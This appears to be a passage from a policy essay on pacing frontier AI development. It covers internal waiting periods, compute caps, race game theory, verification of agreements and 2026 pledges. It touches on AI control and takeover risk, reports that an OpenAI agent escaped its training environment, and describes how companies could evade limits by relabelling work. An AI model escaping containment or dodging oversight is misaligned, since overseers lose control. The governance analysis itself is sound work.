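A waiting period therefore slows developers down only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, and much more during an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as a political advantage. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule, because if they are right it will hardly slow anyone down.

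The losses add up over successive models. Thirteen models, each 20% better for research than the last, would make research about ten times as fast. A 14-day wait for each model would set research back by a total of 30 days, and a 60-day wait would set it back by 130 days, provided that each wait ended before the next model arrived.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar totals from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They point out that both delays are well short of the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

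The AI Futures Project also ran the model. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians from very wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies from January 2027 to every small improvement in a model.

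Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, made a simpler estimate. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, and that no progress would happen during each 14-day wait. Even then, the waits would add only 84 days. If the old model kept working during each wait and each new model had a 20% advantage over it, the waits would add 14 days.

### The six-week pretraining delay

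Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's estimate, from the AI Futures Project's model, is that stopping pretraining for six weeks while the rest of the company's research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

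Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. If Anthropic releases its next model six weeks late, it may lose customers for those six weeks. But its researchers can make up much of the lost time by looking for better algorithms to use in a later training run and by running other experiments on the idle chips.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a deception that blatant. Outsiders can't easily settle this, but the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its weights harder to steal, because a thief could run a stolen model without any of Anthropic's limits.

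### What would safety research gain?

In the earlier worked example, capabilities research ran at 3.2 times its unaided pace and restricted safety research at 1.5 times, so a two-year lead lasted 14 months. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and makes capabilities research 20% faster than the last one did. If capabilities researchers had to wait 14 days before using each model, their pace would fall from 3.2 to 3.1 times the unaided pace, and the lead would last about 15 months. With a 75-day wait, they would spend most of each quarter on the previous model, so their pace would fall to 2.8 times and the lead would last 19 months.

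The longer wait slows capabilities research by only 14% but makes the lead last a third longer, because the lead shrinks at a rate equal to the difference between the speeds of capabilities and safety research. The same wait extends the lead by more when safety research is faster. If agents did the half of safety research that people can check, and people with restricted assistants did the rest, safety research would run at about 2.1 times its unaided pace. The 75-day wait would then make the lead last about three years instead of 21 months. These figures assume that every pace is constant, and further acceleration would shorten the lead in every case.

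The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule, under which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the same example, capabilities researchers would always be three models behind and would work at 58% of their normal pace. Their pace would fall from 3.2 to about 1.9, not far above that of restricted safety research.

The value of the extra time also depends on when developers slow down. Carlsmith thinks the best time is a "sweet spot" when AI can already transform safety research but cannot yet overpower people. If developers slow down too early, safety researchers have plenty of time but only weak AI to help them, and if developers wait too long, they may no longer be able to control their systems.

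The best time to slow down is earlier for restricted safety research than for safety research done by agents. Researchers who approve every step gain only a little from a better assistant, so they lose little if frontier development stops early, and they need many more months to do the same work. A developer that plans to use agents has more reason to wait until the agents are good. The AI Futures Project likewise wants most of the slowdown to come late, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI can help most with alignment. It expects a fixed cap on compute to cause most of its delay at lower levels of capability, whereas its nine-month rule would allow faster progress early and slower progress later.

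Waiting until late is risky, though, because nobody knows exactly where the sweet spot ends. To use all of it, a developer would have to judge very accurately what its systems could do if they turned against people.

Slowing frontier development normally delays safety researchers' access to better AI too, but a waiting period avoids part of that delay. Anthropic's version forbids only research aimed at improving capabilities, so its safety researchers can use the new model from the first day, though they get the next model later than they otherwise would.

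They can also use the wait to test the new model before it helps build its successor. Two weeks is short for this. If a failure appears only after a model has worked for two days, testers can run many such tests in parallel but only seven in sequence. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to find, such as those that arise in swarms or during long tasks, and therefore suggests a legally required wait that starts at 10 days and could rise to 90.

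### Could companies get round the limits?

A company banned from using its new model for capabilities research could do that research with the model anyway and call it something else. The AI Futures Project expects most research to involve both safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two, because the company would know far more about its projects than the regulator would.

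annawang's rule avoids the problem by forbidding nearly everything. Nobody in the company could use the new model for anything except safety testing until the wait was over. This is much easier to enforce, but it also keeps the model from safety researchers who want it as an assistant. The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt safety research from its nine-month rule, but would drop the exemption if companies abused it.

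It also proposes making companies publish their safety research. The government would require them to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and to publish nearly all the code and results from that compute. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies would keep their best production code out of any experiment they had to publish, so safety researchers might study systems unlike the ones that matter.

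Companies could also exploit the definition of a new model. If a law covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could avoid it by making many small improvements, none of them significant. annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains count once they add up. If the wait starts with an early version, most of it may pass while the company is still training the model, and the rule will barely slow the company down. Under annawang's proposal, the wait starts when the developer gives an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact weights. annawang decided against banning further training during the wait because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing.

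None of these rules works if a company has unmonitored computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a simple delay requires an audited record of the company's compute use, because researchers could otherwise run the delayed model on unmonitored chips. The logs that Dean and Larsen want companies to keep would help, because they would record who used a model internally, which model it was and which research jobs it started each time. An auditor could then search the logs for any use of a model during its delay.

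Dean and Larsen warn that a company can misclassify capabilities work even if no one means to deceive. When a company is close to its limit, each manager has a reason to classify a borderline project as something other than capabilities work. Evaluators inside the company could ask about such projects, and Anthropic has already let some evaluators in.

A direct cap on compute would need the same records but could slow research more. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay about a third as long. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company without a cap uses about two-thirds of its compute for capabilities, so it would have to cut that share by more than three-quarters.

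Lifland prefers both caps and waiting periods to the other half of Amodei's speed limit, in which the government blocks models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Altman and Brockman's thresholds have the same form. This approach is better in principle because it slows a company only when there is danger, and the AI Futures Project once described a version of it as its ideal. But someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company will press for a favourable answer. Bowkis and colleagues also think people make this kind of judgement badly. Caps and waiting periods are cruder, but they leave much less room for dispute because they only require counting chips or days.

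### Regulatory capture and lost benefits

Amodei acknowledges that when Anthropic argues for regulation, people accuse it of regulatory capture, that is, of asking for rules that it can easily afford and that will burden its competitors. The accusation has some force against parts of his November plan, because licensed testing and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than they cost Anthropic.

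The charge is less convincing against a waiting period, which would most hold back whichever company has the best model. A company that is catching up may have no model advanced enough for the rule to apply, and can carry on as before while the leader waits. annawang would also exempt models below a minimum capability. Amodei's other positions don't fit the charge very well either. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance to protect AI companies from being sued for harm.

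Another risk is that officials will use government power against companies they dislike. The AI Futures Project points out that a hostile government could single out a company more easily through risk assessments than through a compute limit, which applies to all frontier companies equally. For a similar reason, Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process.

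Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For people in that position, a four-month delay could be fatal. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably turn into a long slump, because AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, and that humanity might then never build superintelligence. wolajacy considers that worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

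This is a stronger argument against a halt than against a wait. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a company could keep training and selling models, and only its capabilities researchers would have to work without the newest one. The AI Futures Project expects that under its nine-month rule the public would get new models before companies use them for their own AI research. A wait of a few months might frighten investors a little, but the companies would keep their revenue.

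Going slower might also prevent some mistakes that cause long delays. Parrack (2026) observes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. A company that avoided a few such setbacks could recover the 37 days it would lose to a 14-day wait, though nobody has shown that a wait would have prevented OpenAI's.

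### Rivals who keep going

A company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a less careful one. Amodei hopes that good practices will spread by example. He tells people who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also sets an example by racing to superintelligence, and that competitors follow that too.

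Amodei will not adopt the longer wait of 60 to 90 days without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström finds this indefensible, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. The disagreement depends on what happens when one careful company falls behind. If its competitors would reach the same point a month later and handle it worse, the careful company gives up its influence over what comes next in exchange for a one-month delay.

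Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a way to limit that loss. One company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would start again if competitors didn't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. During the pause, safety researchers with restricted assistants would be working on a frontier that had stopped advancing, at least inside their own company. The plan is weakest at the decision to restart, because competitors might respond with vague promises or partial measures, and Irving concedes that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence.

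A law would bind every developer in the country, which removes the problem of domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies observed a 60-day wait, and it delayed them by the four months that Gould and Bostock calculate, they would lose a third to two-thirds of that lead.

The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less advanced algorithms to steal. Parrack adds that a lead is worth little if a spy can steal it overnight, and that American companies could use the extra time to improve their security.

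Parrack also thinks the few months' lead in research matters less than the roughly nine-to-one American advantage in compute. A leading American company has around 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that, with equally capable AI, the American company would do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research doesn't divide neatly among machines. It could still match its rival's pace with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. The argument fails if China gets many more chips, or if it pools its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

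Lifland doubts that any of this would gain enough time. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, even with AI doing some of the research, and no American lead is that long. In his view, the United States should pause as soon as it can and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

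## Could rival developers agree to the same limits?

The argument against restricted assistants is that safety research falls behind because capabilities researchers use agents and safety researchers don't. If every developer kept agents out of capabilities research too, that difference would disappear. Some industry leaders would welcome a joint slowdown. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and asks why such agreements are hard.

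### When does it pay to hold back?

In July 2026, Axios ran the headline "AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown." In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Carlsmith thinks the outlook for AI development may be more hopeful than that, because a country that races may also destroy itself.

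In his example, each of two countries believes there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To calculate payoffs, suppose a country values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 40, a shared future at 70 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. These values are invented. The table shows one country's payoffs, and its rival's are symmetrical. In the last two columns, the chance of extinction is lowered to 20% if the country finishes first and 30% if its rival does.

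| This country's choice | High danger, rival holds back | High danger, rival races | Low danger, rival holds back | Low danger, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 63 | 16 | 63 | 28 |
| Race | 50 | 33 | 80 | 54 |

When the danger is low, racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is high, the best choice is to copy the rival. Holding back scores 63 and racing 50 if the rival holds back, but racing scores 33 and holding back 16 if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is then stable without any punishment for breaking it, but a mutual race is stable too.

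With these values, a country will hold back alongside its rival only if it thinks racing alone carries more than a 37% chance of extinction. A government that put the risk at 5–8%, as Dalrymple now does, would race even if holding back removed the danger entirely. The threshold would fall to 19% if the countries were less hostile and each valued a future led by its rival at 80 and a shared one at 90.

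Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive a similar threshold from a more detailed model of two states. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing removes it. A mutual pause is stable for a state if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P / 0.15 − 1.

C is the ratio of the harm from losing control of AI to the benefit of a safe victory. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, P is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B measures how much speed a state gains by racing while the other pauses. For evenly matched states (P = ½) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), with B at 1.5, both states race if C is below the threshold of about 1.6. If C is above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Between those values, they need to trust each other to pause.

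A state that is behind needs more persuading. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the threshold for the other state rises to about 3.7, while the leader would join a mutual pause at any C. The model probably makes restraint look easier than it is, because no real pause would reduce the risk to zero. Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is growing, but much of their evidence is opinion polls, open letters and summit declarations, which require little of governments.

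### How sure does each side have to be?

In the high-danger version of the table, a country should hold back only if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will too. That confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If a company has four competitors, each 85% likely to hold back independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 52%.

Confidence also depends on how quickly each side can tell that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. A firm wants to stop once the risk from going further outweighs the gain in profit, provided its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point. If they find out very slowly, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain.

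Each firm may also suspect that the other would never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can make things worse at first, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

Even a successful agreement between these firms might leave the public in great danger. Suppose another year of progress would raise all future profits by 20% and carry a 10% chance of human extinction. A firm that cared only about profit would continue. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the level of risk, but real developers disagree about it. As Carlsmith points out, someone who doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless of what others do and see no reason to sign an agreement.

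### Three possible agreements

Developers could agree to restrict AI in all AI research, to restrict it only in capabilities research, or to keep to a common pace, which could be zero. The table uses the speeds from the earlier worked example. In that example, capabilities research with agents runs at 3.2 times its unaided pace, restricted research runs at 1.5 times, and safety research runs at 2.1 times when agents do the half of the work that can be checked. The last two columns show how a two-year safety lead changes if each unit of capabilities progress requires one or two units of safety work.

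| Agreement | Capabilities pace | Safety pace | One unit of safety work needed | Two units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2× | 1.5× | gone in 14 months | gone in 5 months |
| Restricted assistants in all AI research | 1.5× | 1.5× | stays at two years | gone in 16 months |
| Restricted assistants in capabilities research only | 1.5× | 2.1× | grows by 7 months a year | gone in 27 months |
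| Common pace, equal to research without AI | 1× | 1.5× | grows by 6 months a year | gone in four years |
| Pause | 0 | 1.5× | grows by 18 months a year | grows by 18 months a year |

Restricting all AI research removes the asymmetry, but that may not be enough. If safety research was already falling behind before AI arrived, equal restrictions would not stop that. With two units of safety work needed, the lead would last two years if nobody used AI but only 16 months if everyone used restricted assistants, because the assistants speed up both fields.

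Restricting only capabilities research does more for safety but, like a waiting period, it gives developers a reason to relabel capabilities work as safety work. A developer could break the agreement overnight by instructing its safety teams' agents to do capabilities research.

A common pace limits how fast capabilities advance and lets each developer choose its own methods. Carlsmith wants any such arrangement to leave room for alignment research, including automated alignment research, and to include a way of approving the next stage of development. He imagines standards that apply again at each level of capability, rather than one pause that ends when somebody declares the problem solved. The pause in the table slightly overstates how well restricted research would do, because safety researchers would eventually run out of things to learn from existing models.

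The AI Futures Project warns that chips would pile up during a long slowdown, so if an agreement collapsed, the race could resume much faster than before. Its own plan for an international deal therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Carlsmith mentions a similar idea, in which countries build their data centres so that the other side can attack them if cooperation fails.

### What would inspectors have to see?

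The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. It lists what a party might attest to, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied, the amount of compute, and what a finished model is used for.

Large training runs are the easiest to find because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. One proposed treaty, with a coalition led by the United States and China, would cap the number of operations in a training run and track the chips. Limits on algorithmic research are much harder to verify because a researcher can test a better algorithm in a small experiment. Carlsmith counts this difficulty among the main obstacles to a long pause.

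Checking how a developer uses its chips is harder than counting them. Under the simplest rule the AI Futures Project considers, a company must use all its compute to serve outside customers, which amounts to a pause. A company could get round it by stockpiling training data beforehand, or by having a customer generate data and send it back. Inspectors inside the company could look for such evasion, and software could produce proofs of what the chips had run. A company would probably have to tamper with its own hardware to defeat those proofs. The AI Futures Project thinks companies are unlikely to tamper with their hardware but governments might, so an agreement between countries would need devices such as network taps in the data centres. It would also have to deal with secret data centres.

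A ban on research agents would require inspectors to check what a company's staff use AI for. An agent writing training code and an agent writing a customer's website both run a finished model on the same kind of chip, so an inspector could tell them apart only by reading the requests, which contain trade secrets. The AI Futures Project suggests using an AI as the inspector, since its operators can wipe its memory afterwards, but both sides would then have to trust that AI.

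If an agreement covers only capabilities research, inspectors would also have to judge what each project is for. Suppose two researchers each train a small model for half an hour on one chip, one to make it less sycophantic and the other to make it better at coding. Their programs may differ only in their data, and either result might help with both goals. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and gives RLHF as an example. An agreement that treats all AI research alike avoids this problem, but inspectors would still have to distinguish AI research from ordinary software work.

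Slow inspection would make cheating worthwhile. Suppose everyone agrees to use restricted assistants, but one developer secretly goes back to agents. Its capabilities research then runs at 3.2 times its unaided pace, while its rivals' runs at 1.5 times. If inspectors catch it after two months, its rivals need a little over two more months to catch up. If inspectors take six months, its rivals need almost seven. An agreement would therefore need frequent inspections and some way to take back what the cheater had gained.

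Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a moratorium could be unworkable without verification, even when it is in both states' interest (citing Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). Researchers still need to work out how to find back doors hidden in large numbers of chips and how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. The think tank IFP wants governments to speed up this work, which is one of seven areas covered by its 23 recommendations on automated AI research, according to Clark (*Import AI 468*, 2026). Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, compares the task to nuclear arms control.

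### What have companies and governments promised?

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement that 1,386 of them have signed, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta AI. They warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control AI, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

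In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked for ways to slow AI development, but they did not promise to use them. They did not call for a pause or propose a speed limit, and their signatures do not bind their employers. OpenAI said in its own statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that the company hoped to contribute to the tools for doing so. John Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

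In September, Pachocki went further, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established", and wanted those bars to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. A shared bar could help with the stag hunt, because each developer would know in advance when the others were supposed to slow down.

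But Pachocki did not say where the bars should be. He promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", without saying what would make it necessary. He also argued for continuing because society will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls that argument circular. IFP's somewhat more definite approach is for policymakers to identify beforehand which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous, set thresholds, and give companies incentives to move resources elsewhere once they cross them.

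The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups. An incident channel could keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it doesn't limit which AI systems developers build.

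Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up minimum guardrails, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

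US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both countries kept to the agreement, AI companies could go on automating their research.

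In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country that is behind has more reason to keep racing. In Shenzhen, however, the leader of the country that is ahead argued against regulation. Xi may have been sincere, or he may have hoped to slow that rival. Nobody can tell which from a speech, and an offer to admit inspectors would be much better evidence of sincerity.

### Does safety need an international pause?

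Lifland expects safety to need many years of slowdown, so he wants an American pause to lead to an international agreement. The pause would be partly a way to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, American companies would start again, but as slowly as they could without losing.

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying them. A slowdown by the United States alone can therefore provide about a year of extra time, whereas an agreement might provide decades. In the group's hypothetical example, AI has a 75% chance of taking over if development goes at full speed. Good American regulation that kept the country ahead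 of China might still leave a chance of around 40%.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He also thinks AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if he no longer believed it could be done safely. But he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

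Amodei's estimates imply that a slowdown would be hard to achieve without China. He wants one or two extra years, but he puts the lead over China at 12 months at most, so even one year would use all of it. Export controls might lengthen the lead, though they might also make China less willing to cooperate. A two-year slowdown would probably require Chinese developers to slow down as well.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much safety work is left. Suppose it would take ten years without AI. If restricted assistants made safety researchers 1.5 times as fast, it would take almost seven. If agents did the half of the work that people can check, it would take nearly five. To finish within a one-year lead, safety research would have to go ten times as fast, which in the earlier examples is possible only if agents do nearly everything and experiments cause almost no delay. Amodei's position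 is therefore most plausible if little work remains or if developers can soon trust agents with most of it. Lifland doubts both, and calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research nebulous. Anyone who wants to keep safety research restricted needs an international agreement even more than Lifland does, unless little work remains.

Lifland's plan has weaknesses too. Nobody has measured how much safety work remains, so "many years" is a judgement. The plan also depends on China responding to an American pause with restraint. If China instead closed the gap at a steady rate, the United States would lose about a quarter of its lead during a three-month pause.

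Carlsmith estimates how much a delay would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A slowdown that reduced the risk from 75% to 40% would far exceed that threshold, even if it took several years. This calculation assumes an ideal slowdown, and Carlsmith worries that a real one could concentrate power or strengthen the relative position of authoritarian governments.

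That last worry is also Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause. It is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, or to an agreement that China could secretly break. It is a much weaker objection to a pause that also binds China and that inspectors can check, since no authoritarian state would then be building powerful AI first. In January, Amodei said that a joint slowdown would be difficult to enforce, and better verification could make enforcement easier.
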